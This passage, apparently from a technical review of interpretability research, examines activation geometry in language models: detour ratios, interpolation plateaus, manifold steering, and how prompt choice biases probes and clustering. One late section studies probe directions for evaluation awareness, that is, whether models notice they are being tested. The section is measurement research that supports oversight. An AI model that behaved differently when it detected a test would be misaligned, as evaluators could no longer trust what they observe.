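The method groups features with large positive or negative values of J, then checks whether the codes of each group vary in only a few directions. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model and a simpler measure of how often features fire together separated the topics most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them clearly. Li and colleagues found that features that fire together tend to point in similar directions, but this link may be too weak to sort just nine features.

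Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama. It also found a new group that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because under dilution a feature can belong to several stretches or even several concepts, which blurs the groups.

### A family of features or one continuous variable

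Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count in a line of text can be described in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features whose activity rises and falls along the line, for example one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the strengths of these features give the count. The count is also a position on one continuous curve, which the ten features reconstruct closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions.

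Separately trained dictionaries should find the same features if those features are the model's basic units. If the curve is the basic unit instead, a larger dictionary could divide it into more pieces, and different dictionaries could place the boundaries differently. Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which supports treating the features as basic. However, they suggest that the start of the line may fix where the first feature lies and so determine the rest, in which case a continuous curve with a definite beginning could also produce repeatable features. The poor match between individual features in Llama supports treating the curve as basic.

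The readings also differ on what should happen when a researcher changes a single feature. If features are the basic units, raising one should increase only the corresponding property. If the curve is basic, raising one feature pushes the activation vector off the curve, into a region the model rarely encounters. Bhalla and colleagues propose this as one reason why steering models with individual features often works badly, but they didn't compare the two kinds of change directly. The successful substitutions in Claude don't settle the matter, because they replaced the whole average vector or its part in the six dimensions. The smooth shift from Wednesday to Thursday doesn't settle it either, because gradually exchanging one discrete feature for another could also change the probabilities smoothly.

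The continuous description has a practical advantage for measuring distances between prompts. For example, a token at 40 characters activates the feature for 35–55, a token at 60 activates the one for 45–65, and a token at 140 activates neither. If a researcher compares only which of the ten features are active, the token at 40 may share none with either of the others and so be equally far from both. Positions on the curve preserve the order, with 40 closer to 60 than to 140. To use these positions, however, the researcher must already know which quantity the curve represents. Before examining the features, Gurnee and colleagues had tried to find the counting mechanism with direct readouts, but they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

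## Gaps and boundaries between groups of prompts

Two groups of prompts can have an empty region between them, where no prompt's activation vector lies. They can also have a boundary between them, where a small change in the vector causes a large change in the model's output. Either can exist without the other. Researchers look for empty regions by finding the shortest path from prompt to prompt. They look for boundaries by gradually moving an activation vector from one prompt's position to another's.

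### Shortest paths and the detour ratio

The search for empty regions uses a graph in which each prompt is a point:

1. Join each prompt to its k nearest neighbours with edges, and give each edge a length equal to the distance between its ends.
2. Find the path along these edges from prompt A to prompt B with the smallest total length.
3. Divide that length by the straight-line distance between A and B.

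The result is the detour ratio:

detour ratio = (length of shortest path from A to B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖,

where h_A and h_B are the activation vectors of the two prompts. The ratio can't be less than 1, because no path is shorter than a straight line. For prompts spaced evenly along a line, it is exactly 1. For many prompts spaced around a circle, opposite prompts have a ratio of π/2, or about 1.57, because the path has to follow half the circumference. A high ratio therefore seems to show that the straight line crosses a region the data avoid.

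The ratio can miss an obvious gap because it detects paths that bend around something, rather than empty space. Suppose six prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. With k = 3, each prompt has only two neighbours on its own side, so its third edge crosses the gap. Every path then runs along the line, and every ratio is 1. With k = 2, no edge crosses the gap, and the graph splits into two pieces with no path between them.

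Measuring a path by its total edge length also gives different results from counting its edges. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) proves that on large samples, the number of edges in the shortest path approaches a distance that is counterintuitive and can mislead machine-learning methods. Paths with few edges tend to go through sparse regions, because edges are longer there. Using the edge lengths helps when they vary, but in a high-dimensional cloud they may hardly vary.

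### The ratio in a cloud with no gaps

A detour ratio means little without a null model, as the author's own calculations below show. In any cloud of points, two prompts that share an edge have a ratio of exactly 1, because the edge is the straight line between them. Their ratio therefore isn't evidence that the space between them is populated.

Two prompts that don't share an edge can score far above 1 even when no gap separates them. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud with 5,376 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are about 103.7 apart. If the cloud has 207 points and k is 8, the edges average about 101.8, only 2% less. A path of three edges is therefore about 305 long, while the straight line between its ends is about 104.

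| Edges in the shortest path | Rough share of pairs | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | exactly 1 |
| 2 | 60% | about 2.0 |
| 3 | 30% | about 2.9 |

The shares come from a random graph with 207 points and about 15 edges per point. They are only approximate for a Gaussian cloud, where points near the centre have extra edges. But pairs with a ratio near 3 would still be common, and the ratio would mostly reflect the number of edges.

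The middle of the straight line between two points is also empty in such a cloud. The midpoint is about 52 from each of the two points and about 90 from every other point. A researcher who found no other prompt near the midpoint between two prompts would find the same for almost any other pair.

Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, which lowers the expected ratio. In a Gaussian cloud with 20 effective dimensions, the edges would be about 30% shorter than a typical distance, so three edges would give a ratio of roughly 2. The expected ratio also depends on k and the number of prompts, so it has to be recalculated for each study, most simply by simulation. Researchers can reuse the matched Gaussian clouds from the test for clusters if they use the same k for every graph. If pairs from different groups have much higher ratios in the real cloud than comparable pairs have in the artificial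 ones, the real cloud has some structure beyond its covariance.

Within the real cloud, pairs from the same group are a fair control only if they don't share an edge, because pairs that share an edge automatically score 1. Repeating the calculation for several values of k would show whether the result depends on a few long edges.

### A worked example with 207 prompts

An exploratory write-up on Gemma 3 27B illustrates the procedure. It is unreviewed, and a forum's automated filter rejected it, so its results don't count as evidence about the model.

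The write-up took activation vectors from layer 40 for 207 prompts, including factual completions, contradictions, safety questions and 100 Wikipedia sentences. DBSCAN divided the prompts into five groups of 14 to 84. The write-up then built a graph with k = 8 and calculated detour ratios for five pairs:

| Prompts | Groups | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" and a description of a cat | Different | 2.72 |
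| "The capital of France is" and a request for a lighthouse story | Different | 2.95 |
| "The capital of France is" and a sentence about rain | Different | 2.67 |
| "The capital of France is" and "The longest river in Africa is the" | Same | 1.000 |
| Two versions of the cat description | Same | 1.000 |

The write-up interprets the high ratios as evidence of voids between the groups, and the two ratios of 1.000 as controls that rule out noise. But any two prompts that share an edge would have a ratio of exactly 1.000, so the controls can't show that the method would give low ratios when there is no gap. The three high ratios are close to those of three-edge paths in the isotropic cloud. The write-up doesn't report how many edges the paths had or compare the ratios with a null model.

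That doesn't prove the gaps are absent. The write-up also estimates that the cloud has only 4 to 10 dimensions locally. If so, neighbours should be much closer than in the isotropic cloud, and the expected ratios could be lower. A simulation with matching covariance would be more informative than either the controls or the isotropic calculation.

The five pairs are also a small sample of the 21,321 possible pairs among 207 prompts. All three pairs from different groups include "The capital of France is". If that prompt happened to be poorly connected to the rest of the graph, all three ratios would be high for the same reason.

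The write-up's strongest clustering result comes from a separate set of 64 prompts describing changes in cognitive state. At layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, these prompts had a silhouette score of 0.798, which the write-up supported with the circular kind of label shuffling. It reports that strong clustering did not recur in five other models, with scores of 0.10 to 0.23, and suggests that the high score may be specific to Gemma 3 27B and its SAE. The other five scores came from raw activations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the SAE.

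### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

Interpolation tests how the model responds to points between two prompts, whether or not any real prompt lies there. The model reads prompt A, but at one layer and token the researcher replaces its activation vector with

h(α) = (1 − α)h_A + αh_B.

At α = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at α = 1 it equals the vector from prompt B. The later layers process the new vector as usual. If the output changes at a steady rate as α rises, the test shows no boundary. If the output hardly changes, then changes quickly, then hardly changes again, the path has crossed a boundary between two stable regions.

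In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim ran an early version of this experiment on the small model GPT-2, described in *Interim research report*. He rotated activation vectors from ten-token texts in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When he started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect.

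The experiment is based on the theory that a model using superposition has to suppress small false readings from overlapping features. Heimersheim cautions that the results may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar vectors. He also lost confidence in a second finding, that directions towards other real activations have more effect than random ones, after later work pointed to problems with the baseline.

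### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's vector after the first layer, using 50 evenly spaced values of α. For each value, they measured how far the final-layer vector moved from its original position and divided this by the distance it moved at α = 1. On this scale, a straight diagonal line means the output changes at a constant rate.

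The first experiment used six pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. In one pair, "The house at the end of the street was" was followed by either "very" or "in", which call for different continuations. As the activation was moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. For a pair ending in "cloud of mist" and "cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. The researchers conclude that dissimilar prompts tend to occupy different stable regions, while similar ones tend to share a region. In larger Qwen2 models, however, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller.

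The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In both families, larger models had steeper jumps. The jump also became steeper during training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. This is evidence that the boundaries come from learning and not from the transformer design alone.

A steeper average curve could mean that models gain more regions, or that the boundaries between existing regions become sharper. Janiak and colleagues examined this by mapping OLMo-7B's responses across a flat slice through three activation vectors. The responses changed gradually across the slice early in training, but later the slice had distinct regions with increasingly sharp edges.

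These regions don't necessarily separate whole prompts. After only one layer, the last token's vector still depends heavily on the token itself. When two prompts are unrelated, the model also keeps prompt A's earlier tokens throughout, so at α = 1 it combines the other prompt's ending with prompt A's context. The boundary therefore separates two responses to a changed ending. Later layers might show different boundaries between topics or tasks. The group mentions preliminary signs of the same effect at later layers but gives no results.

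The effect may also vary by model. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They didn't test Gemma 3 27B, but the exception is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it has such regions.

### How plateaus arise

In later work on GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. The number of layers between the replacement and the measurement mattered most. They then held the outputs of one kind of sublayer constant during the interpolation and let the rest of the network respond. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely.

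A boundary can appear where the cloud of points has no gap. If each feed-forward part pulls points slightly towards one side or the other, points that are evenly spaced at an early layer can form two tight groups by the last layer. Researchers could then correctly find no gap at the early layer and a boundary in the final output.

Boundaries are also closer in some directions than in others. In the preprint *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six models, mostly at layer 2. For each direction, they measured the angle at which the response crossed a fixed threshold. They compared single directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and language with mixtures of two.

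They summarise the boundary between two directions by an exponent p. If s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of each direction in the mixture, measured relative to how far the activation can move along that direction alone, the boundary satisfies

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1.

When the exponent p is 2, only the total size of the change matters, so mixing the directions makes no difference. When p is above 2, a change that mixes the directions evenly must be larger than a change along a single direction before the output changes. In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for SAE decoder directions, compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for principal components, random directions and averages of random activation differences.

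With an exponent p of 2.42, the boundary is only about 6% further away along an even mixture of two directions than along a single direction (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p)). The effect was consistent across all six models, but it doesn't establish why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that models may have learned general robustness, or may move unfamiliar activations back towards a curved surface where ordinary ones lie. Their preliminary searches also found directions with high exponents that didn't behave like features.

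### Sudden text changes and shrinking vectors

A sudden change in a model's text doesn't prove that the model crossed a sharp boundary, because greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, even if its lead is tiny. Suppose the probability of " Paris" falls linearly from 0.7 to 0.3 as α rises from 0 to 1, while that of another token rises from 0.3 to 0.7. At α = 0.49, " Paris" leads by 0.504 to 0.496. At α = 0.51, the order is reversed, so the first token changes even though each probability has moved by only 0.008.

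The rest of the text can then change completely, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Identical text over a range of α also doesn't prove that the range is a plateau. In the first half of the example, the probability of " Paris" falls from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing the text.

The write-up on 207 prompts has this problem. One experiment started from "The capital of France is" and moved its layer 40 vector towards the one from the cat description. The model generated the same list of capitals for α from 0 to 0.5, and the same passage about French landmarks from 0.6 to 1. The exact repetition suggests greedy decoding. The text also changed suddenly between the France and Africa prompts, which were in the same group. The write-up argues that this second change affected only the facts, not the kind of text, but it didn't measure the probabilities behind either change.

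Straight interpolation also makes activation vectors shorter. If two vectors have length r and are at right angles, the length of their midpoint is

√((r/2)² + (r/2)²) = r/√2,

which is only 71% of r. In general, two vectors of equal length at an angle θ have a midpoint of length r cos(θ/2). At 60°, that is 87% of r, so the shrinkage is milder when vectors share a large mean. But an output could still change in the middle of a path partly because the vector is unusually short and not because of its direction.

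The layers' own rescaling doesn't remove this effect. A layer that rescales its input produces the same output for short and long vectors in the same direction, then adds that output to the unscaled vector. If the vector is 71% of its usual length, the same addition is about 1.41 times as large relative to it and can change the vector's direction more.

Measuring probabilities, scores or later activations avoids the problem with greedy decoding. Rotating from one vector to the other avoids the shrinkage caused by following a straight line between them. For two vectors of length r at right angles, the halfway point of the rotation is 0.71h_A + 0.71h_B, which also has length r.

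| Experiment | Measure of the output | Path | Avoids sudden token changes | Avoids shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up on 207 prompts | Generated text | Straight | No | No |
| Janiak and colleagues | Final-layer distance and token scores | Straight | Yes | No |
| Heimersheim, rotation test | Next-token probabilities | Constant length | Yes | Yes |
| Shinkle and Heimersheim | Token scores and later activations | Rotation, with length changing steadily between the endpoints | Yes | Yes |
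| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, main test | Distance at the second-to-last layer | Constant length | Yes | Yes |

Plateaus appeared in the experiments that avoided both problems, so neither can be the whole explanation. However, rotation controls a vector's length only at the layer where the researcher replaces the vector. Shinkle and Heimersheim still saw vector lengths drop near the boundary, but plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without the usual normalisation layers. Even with a normal length, a rotated vector can be unlike any vector the model produces by itself.

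### Straight and curved paths

If prompts lie along a curve, a straight path between two of them can leave the region the prompts occupy, while a path along the curve stays inside it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activation vectors of all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, one for each day, and did the same for months, letters and ages.

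For each pair of answers, researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between them. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability often jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of these lines, tokens unrelated to the topic sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

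To measure how unusual the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives without intervention. For each path, they then added up the outputs' distances from this curve.

| Topic | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths did better by a factor of 2.8 on average, partly because of how the group built them. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model unsurprisingly gives those answers along the way. The poor outputs along straight paths are more informative because the method didn't guarantee them.

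The group also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a given sequence of ordinary outputs, without requiring them to follow the fitted activation curve. The resulting paths were closer to that curve than straight lines were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions derived from the same prompts, so it doesn't rule out other paths elsewhere in activation space.

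Geometry may explain why the distance between the answers matters. If the seven days formed a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days would be 90% of the radius from the centre. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day is much nearer than the others. This fits the earlier result from Bhalla and colleagues, who saw smooth changes when they moved between neighbouring days in small steps.

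Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar problem with a quantity that has no natural cycle. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution the list was drawn from. As the mean of the lists varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

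They then tried to shift the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500. Moving straight towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider, which checking only the mean would have missed. Moving along the curve kept the width much closer to 100.

A straight path can also cross a different part of the same curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes this in a model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Some straight paths between the activations for two car positions produced garbled images, while others passed close to the activation for a third position and made the car appear there. The jumps between distant answers in Llama may have a similar cause, though the image model is much simpler.

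All three curve studies come from Goodfire and share several authors. They also need an ordered set of values to fit a curve. No such set connects a question about the capital of France with a request for a lighthouse story, so the results don't show whether a populated path exists between those prompts.

Even for ordered values, the size of the detour poorly predicts its effect on the output. If weekdays lay on a perfect circle, the path along it from Monday to Thursday would be only 1.38 times as long as the straight line, far less than the ratio of 2.9 that can arise in a structureless cloud. Yet straight paths across the actual weekday curve can produce answers that aren't days.

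## How the choice of prompts shapes the result

The shape of a cloud of prompt vectors depends on both the prompts and the model. Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a circle, but a researcher who used only prompts about Monday would not find it. The choice of prompts also affects results that seem to describe the model alone, such as the number of dimensions in a cloud or the direction that represents a concept.

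### What a set of prompts can't show

Two points always lie on a line, and three always lie in a plane. The activations for n prompts span at most n − 1 dimensions after centring, because the centred vectors add up to zero. The twelve month prompts can therefore vary in at most 11 of Gemma 3 27B's 5,376 dimensions, whatever the model has learned. The participation ratio also cannot exceed n − 1. If activations varied equally in all 5,376 dimensions, 96 prompts would give a ratio of only about 93.

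Below that ceiling, the principal axes follow whatever varies most across the prompt set. Suppose that writing a prompt in French instead of English shifts its vector by a distance L. If a fraction p of the prompts are in French, the variance along that direction is p(1 − p)L². This is 0.25L² when half the prompts are in French and zero when none are. When one in a hundred is, the variance is 0.0099L², about 25 times less than with half, and the direction may no longer be among the leading axes. The model represents the difference between the languages equally well in all three cases. Centring the vectors removes any property that every prompt shares, so its absence from the axes isn't evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

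### Topic and form in four prompts

Suppose a set of four prompts covers two topics and two sentence forms. The first coordinate of each prompt's vector depends on the topic, and the second depends on the form.

| | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Law | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

The cooking question is at a distance of 1 from the law question and 3 from the cooking command. Every prompt's nearest neighbour shares its form, and form accounts for 90% of the variance. A researcher might conclude that the model organises prompts by form rather than topic.

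The average question is at (0.5, 0) and the average command at (0.5, 3). Subtracting each average from the prompts of that form moves both cooking prompts to (−0.5, 0) and both law prompts to (0.5, 0). Every prompt's nearest neighbour now shares its topic. The model's activations contain both form and topic, and grouping the prompts by topic is no more correct than grouping them by form. The sizes of the gaps between forms and between topics also depend on the examples. If the second topic were baking instead of law, the gap between topics would probably be smaller.

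The subtraction works because each topic occurs in both forms. If the set contained only cooking questions and law commands, subtracting the average for each form would move every prompt to (0, 0), removing the topic along with the form. No later calculation could show whether topic or form had separated the prompts.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained linear probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate, and the activations for the three types of reasoning hardly overlapped. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the variation associated with the item's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the separation came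 entirely from format.

The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. If each benchmark supplies one type of reasoning, removing the source also removes the type of reasoning, as in the set of cooking questions and law commands. Accuracy would then fall to chance whatever the model represents. The group also steered the model along the directions they had found, and the effect on its reasoning did not differ significantly from that of 20 random directions (p = 0.286). With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the test could have detected only a very consistent effect. The perfect accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents the three types of reasoning separately, but the later tests don't rule that out.

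### Eighteen models and three prompt sets

Guda's preprint compares what three designed prompt sets show about the same eighteen models, of which ten are instruction-tuned and eight are base models. The models have 7 to 120 billion parameters, and their activation vectors have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions.

| Set | Prompts | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained questions | 224 | 14 questions, each in 16 wordings with the same short answer |
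| Story openers | 96 | 12 categories, such as emotional states, with eight different openers each |
| Diverse prompts | 84 | 21 groups of four, including code, mathematics and texts in seven languages |

The 16 wordings combine four two-way choices: the phrasing of the question, the phrasing of the restriction on answers, whether irrelevant text comes first, and the instruction about output format. Guda took the last token's activation vector for each prompt and divided it into four parts at right angles to one another:

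1. P is the part along the model's stored vector for the token it predicts.
2. D is the part along the leading principal axes of what remains, computed across all prompts in the set.
3. S is the part along the leading principal axes of what remains after removing P and D.
4. F is everything else and covers more than 99% of the dimensions.

Only P depends directly on the predicted token, although Guda groups P, D and S as the prediction interface and describes the four parts as increasingly distant from the prediction. D and S are the directions in which a particular set of prompts varies most, so a different set would give different directions.

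Guda also reports that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, at 84° to 87° on average, and suggests that models keep the two apart to protect the prediction from interference. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 89° from any one axis, so chance alone would produce angles slightly closer to 90° than those measured.

### Is the prediction interface the same size in every model?

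In the instruction-tuned models, D averaged about 4 effective dimensions on the constrained questions, and S averaged 10.5. Neither number increased with model width. On the story openers, D averaged 13.6. Guda concludes that the demands of the prompts determine the size of the interface and that larger models don't widen it.

The method for choosing the size of D could in principle have produced this result. It sets the number of axes to the participation ratio of the remaining cloud, rounded to a whole number and limited to between 2 and 12 (4 and 16 for S). If every model had reached the upper limits, the method alone would have given them all the same size.

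The limits never took effect on the constrained questions, so they can't explain the constant size there. They did take effect on the story openers in all ten instruction-tuned models, giving exactly 12 axes for D and 16 for S. But a subspace with 12 axes can't have a participation ratio above 12, and Guda reports values up to 23.4 for D. Those values must come from a calculation without the limit, as one passage of the preprint indicates. According to another passage, the limit is well above the values either set reaches, which can't be correct for the story openers.

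Guda rotated the activations within D or S at every generated token while the models continued 80 of the story openers. Rotating D changed the next token in 64% of cases and often changed the kind of text, while rotating S usually took effect later. The experiment rotated 12 dimensions in D and 16 in S for every model, so it can't show whether larger models use more dimensions for either purpose.

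The prompts may explain more of the constant size than the limits do. Fourteen questions differ from one another in at most 13 dimensions. If each of the four wording choices shifted the vector in its own direction, regardless of the question, they would add four dimensions, for a total of 17. Guda's estimate for P, D and S together is about 15.5. This calculation is incomplete, because the wording choices also interact and F has another 33 to 65 effective dimensions. But every model received the same 224 prompts, and their limited variety could produce similar estimates at any model width.

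The evidence that the size of D doesn't grow with width is also weaker than "scale-invariant" suggests. Across ten models, the correlation between the two was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. On the story openers, the size of D varied fourfold between models, so "constant" there means only that the variation didn't follow width.

### What changed as the prompts became more diverse

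For each part of the activation, Guda divided the average distance from a prompt to its eighth-nearest neighbor by the average distance between all pairs of prompts. A low ratio means that prompts form tight local groups. In all ten instruction-tuned models and all three sets, the ratio at the final layer was lowest in D, higher in S and highest in F.

A cloud of points without groups would give the same order, because the ratio rises with the number of dimensions. For 224 points from an isotropic Gaussian, the ratio is about 0.48 in four dimensions, 0.67 in ten and 0.84 in 45. The measured ratio for D was lower, between 0.21 and 0.27 on the constrained questions, so D seems to contain real groups. Some grouping is unsurprising, because the 224 prompts are 14 questions in 16 wordings each.

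As a control, Guda divided the activations into parts of matching size using only variance, not the predicted token. The ratio then rose from one part to the next 80% as steeply as before on the constrained questions, 71% as steeply on the story openers and 46% as steeply on the diverse prompts. Guda concludes that ordinary principal components miss more of a model's organisation as prompts become less alike.

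The diverse set also has fewer than half as many prompts as the constrained one, and its prompts call for long continuations rather than one-word answers. Many constrained questions share a predicted token such as "Yes", while the diverse prompts would rarely share one, so removing P affects the two clouds differently. Guda acknowledges that the control differs from the main method in more than the use of the predicted token. The study also didn't test whether a random direction or the second most likely token would work as well as the predicted token.

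Surprisingly, prompts from the same group were less similar within F than prompts from different groups, in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. Guda suggests that F contains adjustments specific to each prompt.

Removing D and S could produce at least part of this reversal. In the example with four prompts, subtracting the average for each form left the two questions 1 apart, while a question and a command were only 0.5 apart on average. More generally, removing the differences between group averages makes the average cosine similarity about −1/(m − 1) within a group of m prompts, as with the centred month prompts, and about 0 between groups. D and S probably account for most of the differences between groups, so F could show the reversal in any model. The effect should be weakest in large groups, and all three exceptions occurred in the set with 16 prompts per group. Applying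 the procedure to artificial data would show how much of the reversal comes from removing D and S.

### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3 4B

Small prompt sets make it especially hard to separate a concept from other differences between prompts. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), an exploratory study, examined how Gemma 3 4B represents statements that can't be true or are hard to make coherent. It used 17 logical and philosophical cases, such as a square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case had one standard statement, three rewordings and one similar but coherent control, for a total of 85 prompts.

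Lee classified 24 prompts as contradictions, 32 as paradoxes, 12 as underdetermined questions and 17 as coherent statements, which served as controls. The model's labels matched Lee's for only 55% of the prompts. It labeled 58 of the 85 as paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 contradictions and eight of the 17 controls.

Lee then trained a linear classifier on the last token's activations at each layer to separate coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all five versions of a case together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded statement. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.50 before the first layer and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers based on prompt length or on words and character sequences reached at most 0.54. Shuffling the labels within each case, with a correction for testing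 35 depths, gave a p-value of 0.018.

Lee points out that the result is still ambiguous, because every coherent statement is a control and every other statement is an original or a reworded version of it. The classifier could have detected a difference in how Lee wrote the controls rather than their coherence. For example, the control for the square circle is "A square is drawn inside a circle", which describes an ordinary scene without the technical language of the original. The weak results from words and length make simple versions of this explanation less likely, but they don't rule out a difference in style. There are also only 17 coherent statements, so classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by about 3 points.

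Lee also checked whether the length of the activation vectors affected the geometry. At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. After Lee rescaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26%. A plot of the raw vectors would have mainly shown their lengths. Even with these checks, the prompts didn't form four separate clusters in Lee's plots.

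The study's weakest evidence concerns SAE features. Lee encoded the layer 12 activations with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, picked the two features most active on each class, and then displayed their activity on the same 85 prompts used to pick them. One feature, number 753, fired on 9% of the paradoxes and on no other prompts.

That 9% is three prompts. If a feature fired on three prompts at random, all three would be paradoxes about 5% of the time. Among 16,384 features, some would probably show this pattern by chance, and the features were selected for showing it. The pattern would also be more likely if the three prompts were rewordings of one case, because they would share vocabulary. Lee calls the features candidates and does not claim that they detect paradox. A simple first test would be to choose features using some of the cases and display them on the others.

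### Probe directions and the wording of prompts

A direction that separates two groups of prompts can depend more on their wording than on the concept they are meant to represent. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* using evaluation awareness, which Heidari and colleagues also studied. Like them, researchers usually find the direction by taking the average difference between prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as ordinary use. Some then compare how well it works in different models.

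In a preprint, Noël wrote six ways to frame a prompt as an evaluation and six ways to frame it as ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 pairs, all placed around the same task texts. For each pair, Noël computed a direction in each of ten instruction-tuned models from four families, using activations averaged over all tokens.

Changing the tasks had almost no effect on the direction. Two directions from the same pair of framings, each computed from a separate half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Using the last token instead of averaging gave 0.35, so averaging didn't cause the low similarity.

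About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary one. The average similarity of 0.37 includes pairs that share one of their two framings. Based on these percentages, pairs that share neither should have a similarity of about 0.27. Averaging the directions over six new framings of each kind should also give a more repeatable result, with a similarity of about 0.7 between two such averages.

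Changing the framing even reversed the apparent effect of model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts, using the best layer for each model. When the same evaluation framing was paired with three different ordinary framings, the correlation between score and size across four Qwen2.5 models was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek had earlier reported opposite trends, and both of their values fall within the range of these correlations.

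A correlation across four models can easily be noise, so Noël divided the scored prompts in half and found that each framing pair gave similar trends in both halves. Both upward and downward trends also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The two earlier studies used different models as well as different prompts, so framing is only one possible cause of their disagreement. The upward trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remained after the one correction Noël could apply to their data.

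Noël then estimated how reliably the scores rank models. With k pairs of framings and n groups of task texts, the reliability is

V_model / (V_model + V_framing/k + V_task/n + V_rest/(kn)).

V_model is the variance between the models' average scores. V_framing measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, V_task measures how much they change with the task texts, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Suppose V_model = 1, V_framing = 10, V_task = 1 and V_rest = 0. One framing pair and one group of tasks give a reliability of 1/12, or 0.08. Increasing the number of task groups to 100 raises it only to 0.09, while 100 framing pairs with one group of tasks raise it to 0.48.

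Among the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Reliability was 0.018 with one framing pair. Unlimited tasks could raise it to at most 0.021, and unlimited framings to at most 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would give a reliability of 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. These estimates rest on few models and vary between model families, so nine is a rough guide.

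The prompts used for scoring were also flawed. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels used to construct the directions in Manek's study, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. These results show that a score from one pair of framings is poor evidence for comparing models, though they don't show that models fail to notice tests.

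Guda found that rewording a question had almost no effect on D in instruction-tuned models, though it had a larger effect in some base models. This need not conflict with Noël's results, because Guda's rewordings kept the meaning and the answer the same, while Noël's framings described different situations.

### Do features follow topic or form?

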